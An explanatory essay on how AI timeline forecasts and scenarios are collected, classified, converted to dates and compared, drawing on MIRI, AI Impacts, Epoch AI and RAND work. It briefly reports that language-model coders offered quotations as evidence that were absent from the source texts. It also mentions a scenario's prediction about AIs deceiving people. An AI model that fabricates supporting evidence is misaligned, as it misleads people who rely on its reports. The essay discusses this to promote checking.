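# Cataloguing and comparing AI forecasts and scenarios

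## Forecasts, scenarios and the catalogues that collect them

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are statements about when AI systems will reach given abilities and how that will affect jobs, economies and security. Researchers survey AI experts, and forecasting platforms such as Metaculus combine many users' predictions into one figure. Analysts model computing power or extend past trends in what AI systems can do. Company heads name dates in essays and interviews, and some groups write scenarios, which are stories about how the next few years might go. A catalogue is an organised collection of forecasts or scenarios by several authors, compiled so that readers can see in one place who expects what.

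Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, gives three estimates of when the chance reaches 50%: 2047 from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, about 2033 from the forecasting platform Metaculus in early 2026, and around 2050 from a model that the analyst Ajeya Cotra built in 2020. (Language models wrote most of the report's prose, and the RAND team directed and checked it.) Each estimate is for a different event. The survey asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Metaculus users predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and the platform's criteria set a lower bar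 than many definitions do. Cotra modelled "transformative" AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

### Two forecasts that seem to clash

Before concluding that two forecasts disagree, a cataloguer needs to know the event, the probability, the date of writing and the assumptions behind each. For example, a hypothetical computer scientist's forecast of "AGI by 2030" and a hypothetical economist's forecast of "full automation after 2100" would look like a seventy-year disagreement if listed without those details.

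The computer scientist means that some AI system can do most of the cognitive work that people do. The economist means full automation of labour (FAOL), a survey term for when machines could take over every occupation, including those of surgeons and roofers. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that are easy to confuse: a capability exists, companies build it into widely used products, and society changes measurably as a result. In their example, which resembles the invented one, a researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, and both may be right. How long the stages take is also uncertain. American manufacturing saw its productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after factories began to adopt it, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Wording alone can also change a forecast by decades. In the 2023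 survey, the date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

"By 2030" also doesn't specify how sure the computer scientist is. It could mean near certainty, better than even odds, or a chance large enough to plan for. The same ambiguity makes dates from real forecasts hard to compare. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, includes estimates from 33 superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting political events. In 2022 their median estimate was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. The AI researchers in the survey gave a 50% chance by 2047. The two dates would appear side by side on a chart, although the superforecasters gave half the probability, and for an arguably easier event.

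Those superforecasters answered before the release of ChatGPT, and many people have since moved their estimates earlier. The survey date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and the Metaculus date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. If the economist wrote in 2020 and the computer scientist in 2026, part of the gap between their forecasts may be due to new information from those six years.

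Assumptions are the easiest of the four to miss because forecasters often leave them unstated. Sarma and colleagues state that they largely assume investment and technical improvement will continue, though perhaps at varying rates. They add that another "AI winter", a long slump in AI research, remains plausible. The computer scientist may be making the same assumption without saying so.

Suppose both people reply. The computer scientist, writing in 2026, gives a 30% chance that AGI will exist by the end of 2030. The economist, also writing in 2026, gives a 40% chance that full automation will be possible by 2100, so "after 2100" was a fair short version. Call A(t) the probability that AGI exists by year t, and F(t) the probability that full automation is possible by year t. If full automation cannot come before AGI, the two must satisfy

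F(t) ≤ A(t) for every year t.

One person could believe both A(2030) = 30% and F(2100) = 40% without breaking that rule. Nobody has asked the economist for a figure for A(2030), so we can't tell whether the economist and the computer scientist disagree.

### Dates and probabilities

A forecast, then, is a statement about what will happen, with a date, a probability or both. A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI capability will arrive. (In ordinary English the word means a chart of dates. In this field people say "my timelines are short" when they expect AGI soon.)

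Most careful forecasters spread their expectations for AGI's arrival over many years. The computer scientist could do this by laying out 100 counters along the calendar, with more counters where AGI seems more likely to arrive. Thirty might go on the years up to 2030, 20 on 2031–2035, 20 on 2036–2050, 15 on 2051–2100, and the last 15 on "later or never". This layout is a probability distribution, and adding up the counters from the earliest years onward gives the chance that AGI will have arrived by each date: 30% by 2030, 50% by 2035, 70% by 2050 and 85% by 2100.

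The median date is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Here it is 2035, when the running total reaches 50. So although this forecaster is on record with "AGI by 2030", they think AGI probably won't be here by then.

This forecast has a median but no ordinary average, since "never" has no year to put into the sum. However, the median doesn't show the spread. A colleague of the computer scientist might put 5 counters on the years up to 2030, 45 on 2031–2035, 45 on 2036–2040 and 5 on everything later. The colleague's median is also 2035, but the colleague sees a 5% chance of AGI by 2030 and the computer scientist sees 30%. That difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to prepare for this decade. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, shows the spread in its review of timelines by printing a 10% date and a 90% date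 beside each median.

### Scenarios

A scenario describes one way events could unfold from stated or implied assumptions, with or without a probability. Unlike a forecaster, who says what will happen, a scenario writer works out what would follow if certain conditions held. Convergence Analysis, a think tank that studies AI scenarios, includes outcomes ranging from flourishing societies without work to the total collapse of social structures.

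Scenario writers often aim to inform policy more than to predict. *The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios, from a new AI winter to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. The think tank calls the scenarios "not predictive" and chose them partly for their diversity, so that officials could test a policy against very different futures.

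The "if" in a scenario has a numerical meaning. Suppose the computer scientist sees a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 if spending on computing keeps growing, a 10% chance if it stalls, and even odds between growth and stall. The overall chance is

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%.

A cataloguer who copies down the 50% and drops the condition has overstated the forecast by 20 percentage points.

Adding detail also makes a scenario less likely to come true as written. If a story has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An author can find every step likely and still expect the story as written not to come true. This matters for a narrative such as *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows one path from the AI of that time through rapid gains to AI that automates AI research.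 A cataloguer should not record a date from such a story as the authors' median unless they have said that it is.

Some planners care less about the distinction between forecasts and scenarios. In their RAND paper, Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should use AI forecasts much as defence planners use scenarios. Defence planners may disagree about how likely a crisis over Taiwan is, but they prepare for one anyway. The paper adds that a bare probability is of limited help to an official, because knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening reveals little about whether a given policy would change that chance. This is a good reason to ask conditional questions but a weaker reason to do without probabilities, since nobody can prepare for everything and planners need some judgement of likelihood to decide what to prepare for. The Centre for Future Generations made such a judgement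 when it discarded combinations of assumptions that it considered implausible. A catalogue can hold both forecasts and scenarios, provided that it labels each entry as one or the other.

### Kinds of catalogue

Existing catalogues fall into roughly five kinds: datasets, charts, ledgers, literature reviews and sets of scenarios. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* includes a large dataset of public predictions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) is a chart of how named forecasters have moved their dates since 2023. The *AI Prophecy Index* (2025) is a ledger of past predictions scored against events.

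| Kind of catalogue | What one entry is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset of public predictions | A public statement with a date | MIRI's dataset |
| Literature review | A published model, survey or group forecast | Epoch AI's review |
| Timeline tracker | One forecaster's successive dates | FutureSearch's chart |
| Set of narrative scenarios | One story with its assumptions | Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios |
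| Ledger | A prediction and its outcome | *AI Prophecy Index* |

People who run surveys ask for new forecasts, while cataloguers gather existing ones. Survey results often become catalogue entries. The AI Impacts guide, complete to April 2017, lists ten surveys, the oldest from the 1970s, alongside public statements and written analyses.

### Is there a shared database?

A few web searches found no shared database of AI scenarios that accepts submissions and uses a common format. The existing catalogues are separate efforts.

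The think tank Convergence Analysis started the AI Scenarios Network in July 2024. According to its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, the network was the first to link AI scenario researchers across organisations, and it grew to more than 30 experts. Convergence Analysis still listed it as ongoing work in March 2025. The Centre for Future Generations, whose staff took part, calls it an informal study group in which researchers from civil society organisations met regularly to share ideas and criticise each other's scenarios. Both organisations describe a discussion group, which is useful to scenario writers but gives outsiders no catalogue to search.

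AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* is a collection of stories about advanced AI, some from mainstream entertainment and some by people trying to think seriously about the future. Readers can sort it by theme and by scenario category, such as "fast takeoff" (AI that improves very quickly) or "government project". The compilers welcome submissions, but say that many entries are unfinished and that their ratings are probably inconsistent. Some of the stories come from AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), in which writers draft a short future history, ask for criticism of its realism, and revise until there is little criticism left. The project has no systematic method for choosing which futures to write about, so a large number of fast takeoff stories in the collection would not be evidence that fast takeoff is likely. The collection's categories also don't give the stories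 a common format for dates, probabilities and assumptions.

People have also tried cataloguing scenarios outside AI. FoAM, a network of art and research labs, quotes the aims of the Open Futures Library, a searchable collection to which the public could contribute scenarios on any subject. The library's founders complained that hundreds of projects put scenarios online each year, but that finding and reusing them is very difficult.

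There is some interest in doing the same for AI forecasts. After jessicata compiled many people's claims in *2025 in AI predictions*, one reader wished for a Twitter account that anyone could tag under a prediction to add it to a database.

### The steps of cataloguing

Without a common format, each cataloguer has to make the same series of decisions from scratch. The series has eight steps, and the computer scientist and the economist can serve as test entries.

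1. **Collect.** Decide whose forecasts to include and where to look for them. Keep the exact words, the source and the date. A search for people who have named a year will find the computer scientist and miss everyone who thinks that no year is defensible.
2. **Classify.** Mark each entry as a forecast or a scenario, as the view of one person or a group, and as the output of a model or a personal judgement.
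3. **Convert.** Put the entries into common terms. "AGI by 2030" becomes a 30% chance by the end of 2030 and a median date of 2035, but only because the computer scientist answered the follow-up question. Without that answer the cataloguer has to guess or leave the cell empty.
4. **Define.** Write down the event that each person has in mind. The computer scientist's AGI and the economist's full automation belong in separate columns unless there is a defensible way to translate one into the other.
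5. **Record assumptions.** Note what each forecast depends on, such as continued growth in spending on computing. Note also where the author is silent, since silence is different from having no assumptions.
6. **Update.** When a forecaster changes a date, add the new one and keep the old one. Overwriting it destroys the evidence of how views have moved.
7. **Score.** Compare forecasts with events once their dates have passed. The computer scientist's 30% comes due at the end of 2030, and if AGI has not arrived by then, that single result will not show that 30% was a bad estimate. The economist's forecast comes due in 2100.
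8. **Summarise.** Turn the entries into a table, a chart or a single number. If the economist's median date for full automation is 2115, averaging it with the computer scientist's 2035 gives 2075, which is neither person's date for either event.

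## Collecting and classifying public predictions

MIRI's dataset of public predictions is a useful example of the first two steps of cataloguing, because its users published their spreadsheet and someone later found that they had misread the data. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They gathered 257, the earliest from the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, treated 95 as timelines, and AI Impacts later cut the set to 65.

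### From 257 predictions to 65

Armstrong and Sotala count as a prediction anything that changes what a reader expects of the future. That includes conditional claims and claims of impossibility, so a philosopher who argues that no machine can think has made a prediction. This broad definition helps explain why 162 of the 257 entries gave no timeline.

Some predictions need interpretation before anyone can test them. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted an "Omega point" in 2040, and a cataloguer has to read the paper closely to learn what would count as one. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain logical statement about itself. Armstrong and Sotala suggest recording a weaker claim that people could check, that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI that programmers will have to deal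 with. They accept that the original author may disagree with such a rewording. A cataloguer who rewords a claim this much is partly writing the forecast, which is a strong reason to keep the original wording beside the new one.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives five main reasons for removing entries from the 95:

- Some entries were survey medians. A median summarises many people's answers, so it is a different kind of evidence from one person's public statement.
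- Some were duplicates, where the same prediction had come in from different sources.
- Some people had made several predictions less than ten years apart.
- Some data seemed to come from a biased search, and AI Impacts could not correct the bias.
- Some entries did not seem to be about general AI.

Repeat predictions can distort a summary even when every entry is accurate. If five people expect AI in 2030, 2045, 2050, 2060 and 2080, their median is 2050. If the first person repeats "2030" in three more interviews and the cataloguer records each one, the median falls to about 2037, although nobody has changed their mind. The ten-year rule prevents this, but it also hides changes of mind within a decade, so it suits a dataset that compares different people's views but not one that tracks how views change.

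AI Impacts also corrected typing errors and added some predictions that the original search had missed, so it must have deleted more than 30 entries to get from 95 to 65. Armstrong had converted each prediction into a single year. The median of those years was 2030 both before and after the revision, while the mean moved from 2040 to 2046 because a few very late dates strongly affect it.

### Four types and six methods

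Armstrong and Sotala classify each prediction by how its author reached it and by which of four types of claim it makes. Timelines and outcome predictions state what will happen and often when, such as Alan Turing's 1950 prediction that a machine would pass his test of conversation by 2000. Scenarios state what will happen if certain conditions hold. For example, the economist Robin Hanson argued in 1994 that mass unemployment will follow if human-level AI is cheap to run and easy to copy. Plans are conditional on someone carrying out a particular project. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, for instance, proposed in 2008 that people could build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer. "Issues and metastatements" covers obstacles and general claims about the field, such as David Deutsch's view that AI needs a fundamentally new understanding of knowledge.

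The methods describe the support behind a prediction.

| Method | What supports the prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | An account of what brings AI about | Ray Kurzweil's model of the time to the "Singularity", a point of extremely rapid technological change |
| Non-causal model | A trend, extended without explaining it | Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip |
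| Outside view | A group of similar cases | Many measures of computing have grown exponentially, so AI will too |
| Philosophical argument | Reasoning about what is possible | Lucas's argument that AI is impossible |
| Expert authority | An expert's judgement | A date from an AI researcher who gives no further reason |
| Non-expert authority | The judgement of someone outside the field | A date from a historian or a chief executive |

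A single prediction can use several methods. In his, Kurzweil takes the outside view by grouping computing with biological evolution, uses Moore's law as an input, and relies on his own expertise as evidence that the model is right. Armstrong and Sotala therefore tell readers to adapt or discard the classification scheme where it doesn't fit.

One person can also use different methods at different times. If the computer scientist who expects "AGI by 2030" gives no reason, the method is expert authority. If the same person cites a chart of computing power, the method is a non-causal model. "Expert authority" describes the support for a prediction rather than the person making it.

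### The "expert authority" error

Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts to see whether the two groups predict differently. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert predictions. The charts of waiting times for the two groups looked almost identical, and they also resembled a chart of 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that no category of predictor stood out, so there seemed to be no such thing as an "AI expert" on timelines.

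Four years later, Katja Grace of AI Impacts looked for the column that separated experts from non-experts and could not find one. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced the finding to a misread spreadsheet. Eight columns recorded how each author had reached the prediction, one for each of the six methods plus "restatement" and "unclear". One of these, "expert authority", marked 62 predictions and left 33 unmarked, exactly the group sizes in the paper. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed coding the data with one meaning and said that a miscommunication had led to an analysis with another.

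As Grace reconstructs it, the column divided the predictions like this:

| | Marked "expert authority" | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Author is an expert | Relied on intuition and gave no further reason | Gave a model or an argument |
| Author is not an expert | Relied on what experts think | Relied on anything else |

Five people had predictions on both sides of the comparison: Rodney Brooks, I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Their repeated entries made up only a little over 10% of the data, so they can't account for the whole result. But Grace also noticed that the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel were counted as non-experts, and the journalist Brad Darrach as an expert. On a quick look, about 10 of the 95 entries were obviously doubtful as a record of expertise, and 30 were doubtful for other reasons.

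Mixing groups in this way makes them look more alike. Suppose that 30% of real experts and 50% of real non-experts expect AI within 25 years, a gap of 20 percentage points. If a tenth of the entries in each group belong in the other, the recorded figures are

0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 50% = 32% for "experts", and

0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 30% = 48% for "non-experts".

The gap has shrunk to 16 points. If 30% of each group were misclassified, it would shrink to 8 points, which is too small to detect reliably in samples of 62 and 33. The published comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether experts and non-experts differ.

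Armstrong then compared four groups that AI Impacts had defined by research area and activity. AI Impacts published the results with Grace's post. "AGI researchers" here means people who work specifically on general AI.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
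| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose the 10–25 year range, and their predictions were closer to those of futurists than to those of their colleagues in AI. A single "expert" category would have hidden this even if Sotala and Armstrong had applied it correctly. The figures don't show which group knows more. Working on AGI may give people better information about when it will arrive, but people who already expect it soon also have more reason to work on it.

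Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The percentages in the table are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions. If those were the sizes, the 13% for "others" was a single prediction, and one more would have doubled it.

Some findings still hold because they never relied on the misread column. Recombining the two mislabelled groups shows that 34 of 95 predictions (36%) were for AI in 16 to 25 years. Sarma and colleagues still cite this pattern in their 2026 review as "moving horizon" bias, but warn that the dataset is limited. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the idea that people predict AI for around the end of their own lives. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. In the revised dataset, AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted waiting time (r = −0.017).

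Sotala argues that the broader conclusion also still holds: AI experts are poor at predicting timelines. Experts disagree widely, many of their past predictions have failed, and psychologists find that people rarely develop expertise without feedback. These are good reasons to distrust a confident date from an expert, but they don't show that it is no better than anyone else's, as the invalidated comparison was supposed to.

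### People who speak and people who answer

The MIRI dataset contains predictions from people who chose to make them public, or whose views someone thought worth publishing. This creates selection bias if those people differ from the rest of the field. For example, a field might have 50 researchers who expect AI in 20 years and 50 who expect it in 60. If 20 from the first group and 5 from the second make public predictions, 80% of the collected predictions will be for 20 years, even though the field is evenly divided.

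AI Impacts looked for this effect by comparing the dataset with surveys of similar people. Survey respondents answer because someone asks them, and do so relatively anonymously, so they have less need to say something exciting.

| Survey | Comparable group in the dataset | Median from statements | Median from survey | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel, AI researchers | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
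| Kruel, AGI researchers | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09 | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| FHI | AGI researchers and others | 2033–2062 | 2050 | Within range |
| Klein | Futurists and others | 2030–2062 | 2050 | Within range |
| AI@50 | AI researchers and others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | Within range |
| Bainbridge | Others | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

AI Impacts concludes that surveys give dates roughly a decade later. The four numerical differences average just under ten years, but the average drops to between five and six if the three results within range are counted as zero.

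The groups are also small. For predictions made since 2000, the dataset has 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 others. The largest difference in the table depends on the "others", and AI Impacts elsewhere gives 2101, not 2062, as the median for that group's predictions since 2000. Using 2101 would change the difference from +23 to −16 years.

Two features of the data may instead make the gap between public statements and surveys look smaller than it is. The Kruel interviews fall somewhere between statements and surveys, and AI Impacts included them in both, so some of the same answers appear on both sides of the comparison. Public statements can also make people's expectations look later than they are. Someone who agrees that AI will exist by 2060 may privately expect it by 2035, but the dataset records 2060. A bias towards early dates in public statements is therefore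 plausible, but these figures are too weak as evidence to justify subtracting ten years from survey dates or adding ten to public ones.

The same kind of selection affects newer lists. The compilation by jessicata includes Mark Zuckerberg's prediction of how much of Meta's code AI will soon write and a pseudonymous account's forecast of a benchmark score. Neither came from a representative survey.

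### Extraction by language models

Finding and coding predictions by hand is slow. The research group Arb spent about eight person-weeks collecting and scoring the predictions of three science fiction writers, with five of those weeks spent on collection alone. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tried to speed up the later stages with language models, testing them on a newspaper article by Isaac Asimov. OpenAI's o1 model found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb's readers had found in the article, and gave 7 of those 10 the same accuracy score as Arb. The predictions it missed included a space station and a return to the Moon, which Spicer thinks the model had merged with other predictions about space.

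The number of predictions extracted from the same article also varied between runs. GPT-4o returned 6 to 17, even at the settings meant to make it most consistent, and o1 returned 12 to 17. The size of a catalogue built from one run would therefore depend partly on chance.

People who test systems for extracting predictions usually report precision and recall. Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct, and recall is the share of items in the text that the system found. A system that extracts one prediction correctly, and nothing else, from a book containing fifty has 100% precision and 2% recall.

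Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, measured something close to precision and recall on a harder text, a year-by-year scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Spicer found 33 predictions by hand. OpenAI's o3-mini returned 29, of which Spicer judged 23 valid, a precision of 79%. Two of those 23 were not on Spicer's list, so the model found about 21 of the 33, a recall of roughly 64%. Spicer had missed one of the two even though its sentence contained the words "I predict", which shows that a human list is an imperfect standard for judging a machine.

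Some of the model's errors would be serious in a catalogue of forecasts. Kokotajlo's section on 2024 describes China's leaders privately bringing forward their plans for Taiwan. The model turned this into a prediction with a 2030 deadline, which Kokotajlo had not given. It merged separate claims about the size, cost and training time of AI models into one, which makes them hard to score if only some come true. It also missed statements about what would not happen, such as the claim that AIs would not yet deceive people in clever ways. Because the text is a scenario, treating its sentences as forecasts was Spicer's decision.

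Newer models still miss items. Chausson and Ross (2026), in *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale*, used Claude Sonnet 5 to extract claims from tweets about the 2020 US election and the 2022 football World Cup. Chausson read 720 tweets, listed the claims by hand and compared the lists with the model's. Precision was 88% for the election and 87% for the World Cup. Recall, including partial matches, was 56% and 63% respectively. Exact matches made up only 29% and 23% of the claims listed by hand.

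Most of the mistakes were extrapolations, in which the model reported an implication or assumption of a tweet instead of its stated claim. The model sometimes took sarcasm literally, and sometimes attributed a quotation to the person who had posted it. In a catalogue of AI forecasts, that last mistake would list a journalist who quoted Kurzweil as a second person predicting Kurzweil's date. The percentages are for political claims in tweets and may not apply to dated forecasts. Chausson and Ross recommend using their method to discover which claims exist, and advise against using it to measure how common each one is.

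Precision can be much higher when the task is narrow. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to mark sentences in which news stories cite odds from prediction markets. Two people checked 303 items without seeing the model's labels, and precision was about 98% by either person's judgement. But they saw only items that the model had flagged, so they could not tell how many it had missed. Spot-checking finished catalogue entries doesn't show which predictions were missed either, so a cataloguer also needs to read some of the source texts in full.

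When a model extracts old predictions, its training data may already include how they turned out, which could influence what it extracts. Ning and Zhu (2026), in *Do LLM-derived text features improve electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?*, used a model to extract information from energy news and avoided this problem by testing their forecasts only on prices from after the model's training data ended. A cataloguer can't do this for a prediction from 1970, but can at least separate the tasks by asking the model first for the exact words and the date, and only afterwards whether the prediction came true.

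### Safeguards

Publishing the data exposed the "expert authority" error, as Sotala pointed out in response to Grace. Finding the error still took four years, which suggests that mistakes in public data can go unnoticed until someone has a reason to check. AI Impacts went further and kept the deleted entries on a separate sheet, most of them with an explanation, so that anyone who disagrees with a removal can reverse it.

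With written coding rules, coders know what each category means and later users know what each column records. For the MIRI spreadsheet, one line would have been enough: "expert authority: the prediction rests on expert judgement; this does not record whether the author is an expert." A separate column could then have recorded the author's field.

*Decoding Market Emotions in Cryptocurrency Tweets via Predictive Statement Classification* (Shahiki Tash, Ahani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of rules for classifying predictions. Coders labelled 3,116 tweets as predicting a rise, a fall or no change in price, or as making no prediction. A question such as "Will Bitcoin rise?" does not count as a prediction unless the author clearly implies an answer. If a tweet contains several predictions, the coder records the dominant one. That rule would work badly for AI timelines, where one person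 may give one date for a 10% chance and another for a 50% chance. Even careful rules can contain contradictions. The paper defines a neutral prediction as one of no significant change, yet one of its examples states that future market conditions are uncertain. Two people trying out the rules on a small sample would probably notice the conflict.

A second coder who works independently can show whether the rules are clear enough for different people to apply them in the same way. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

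κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Raw agreement can overstate how reliable coding is, because coders sometimes agree by chance. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), pairs of people rated the reasons that forecasters gave for their predictions. With the ratings reduced to two categories, the pairs agreed 68.6% of the time, but the average kappa was only 0.12. Those averages imply that chance alone would have produced about 64% agreement. Coders of AI timelines should do better on dates, because it is easier to judge whether a text names a year than whether an explanation is good, but they may do no better on a category such as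 "philosophical argument".

A language model can serve as one of the coders. Shahiki Tash and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones and found a kappa of 0.75 on whether a tweet contains a prediction. When a model is used this way, its instructions are part of the coding rules and should be published with the data. jonnyspicer has posted such a prompt, which includes the year of the source text and an instruction to find statements that someone could later judge true or false.

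Models' quotations also need checking. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a study of reliability in AI evaluation, used several language models as coders and found that 8–10% of the quotations they offered as evidence for a code did not appear in the document. Readers can't confirm a code from a quotation that isn't in the source, though the code may still be right. A simple text search for each quotation would flag these cases before they enter a catalogue.

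The mistake in the 2012 paper arose when the data passed from the person who coded them to the person who analysed them, so a second coder would probably not have prevented it. Double coding tests whether people apply a category consistently. Two coders could have agreed on every entry in the "expert authority" column, and Armstrong could still have misread its heading. The spreadsheet needed to come with a written definition of the column.

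## Turning statements into dates and probabilities

A cataloguer who wants to compare or average predictions has to turn sentences into numbers. Stuart Armstrong and AI Impacts used different rules to do this for the MIRI dataset, and the choice of rule moved the average prediction by about two decades.

### One date or two

Armstrong and Sotala wanted to reduce each prediction to the one year in which its author expected human-level AI. If an author gave a year a 50% chance, Armstrong used that year. If the author gave a range, Armstrong took the midpoint and rounded down, so "2030 to 2045" would become 2037. Some authors mentioned only a weaker kind of AI, or a stronger kind such as superintelligence. Armstrong left those dates as they were, because the list had roughly as many predictions of weaker AI as of stronger AI.

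"Within thirty years" was harder to turn into a date because it could mean a range starting now, with a midpoint fifteen years away, or a deadline thirty years away. Armstrong read extracts from the sources and decided case by case.

AI Impacts instead records up to two dates for each statement. The minimum probable year (minPY) is the earliest year by which the statement implies AI is more likely than not to exist. The maximum improbable year (maxIY) is the latest year by which the statement implies AI is less likely than not to exist. A prediction of AI "in about 2045" gets 2045 for both. A prediction that AI will exist by a certain year gets only a minPY, and a prediction that it won't exist by a certain year gets only a maxIY.

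Suppose three people made the following statements in 2000.

| Statement | Armstrong's single date | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI will come in about 100 years" | 2100 | 2100 | 2100 |
| "AI will come within 100 years" | 2050 as a range, 2100 as a deadline | 2100 | None |
| "AI will not be here by 2080" | 2080, or no entry | None | 2080 |

The first two speakers probably don't disagree by fifty years, as AI Impacts points out, but Armstrong's rule can make it look as if they do. The third statement, "after 2080", doesn't fit the rule because it has no midpoint. The speaker thinks AI will not exist by 2080, and that is the only year available.

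The same three sentences give four different averages. The average of the single dates is 2077 if "within 100 years" is read as a range and 2093 if it is read as a deadline. The average minPY is 2100, and the average maxIY is 2090.

The two-date rule has a useful property. If M is a speaker's real median date, then

maxIY ≤ M ≤ minPY.

Someone who denies that AI will exist by 2050 may also doubt that it will exist by 2065, so the maxIY can be too early but not too late. Similarly, the minPY can be too late but not too early. In AI Impacts' example, someone who says AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 gets a minPY of 3000, though they may expect it much sooner.

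This only works if people who make a flat statement think it is more likely than not to be true. The computer scientist with the "AGI by 2030" forecast would get a minPY of 2030, despite giving AGI only a 30% chance of arriving by that year and having a median date of 2035. Both rules also ignore how confident a forecaster is, so "AI might just arrive by 2060" and "AI will certainly arrive by 2060" could end up as the same entry.

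AI Impacts published these results:

| | Armstrong's date, original 95 entries | Armstrong's date, revised dataset | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2040 | 2046 | 2067 | 2067 |
| Median | 2030 | 2030 | 2037 | 2033 |

The last three columns all use the revised dataset, so comparing them shows the effect of the rule. Changing the rule moves the mean by 21 years, more than three times as far as revising the dataset did, but moves the median by only three to seven years. AI Impacts calls its means "fairly meaningless", again because of a few extreme dates, so the medians are the better comparison. Some statements have only one of the two dates, so the medians of 2033 and 2037 cover different sets of statements, and the gap between them is not a window in which the typical predictor expects AI.

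### Ten forecasts in one table

Some forecasters give several probabilities, and a catalogue that keeps only the median loses the rest. In *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines*, written for Epoch AI, Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023) describe each of ten forecasts with the same six numbers: the probability of advanced AI by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the years by which the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

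Five of the forecasts come from models. Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates when developers could afford as much computation as a brain or evolution used. The "semi-informative priors" model starts from how long people have tried and failed to build AI. The other three extrapolate, respectively, the rate of important discoveries, progress in the technology for simulating a human brain, and past shifts to faster economic growth.

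The other five are judgements from a 2022 survey of 738 AI researchers, Metaculus, eight members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023), Cotra personally, and Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). Karnofsky was then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% date | Median date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2031 | 2052 | After 2100 |
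| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | 2044 | After 2100 | After 2100 |
| Rate of discoveries | 4% | 8% | 15% | 2060 | After 3000 | After 3000 |
| Brain simulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2047 | 2064 | After 2100 |
| Shifts in economic growth | 3% | 8% | 21% | 2042 | After 2100 | After 3100 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2029 | 2059 | 2148 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2025 | 2039 | 2193 |
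| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2024 | 2043 | 2104 |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2026 | 2040 | 2077 |
| Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2024 | 2060 | 2241 |

The table records what people and models predicted up to January 2023, so it is not a guide to current opinion. Forecasts have changed a lot since then. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The table covers different events, but few of its forecasters in 2023 would have expected even this one so soon.

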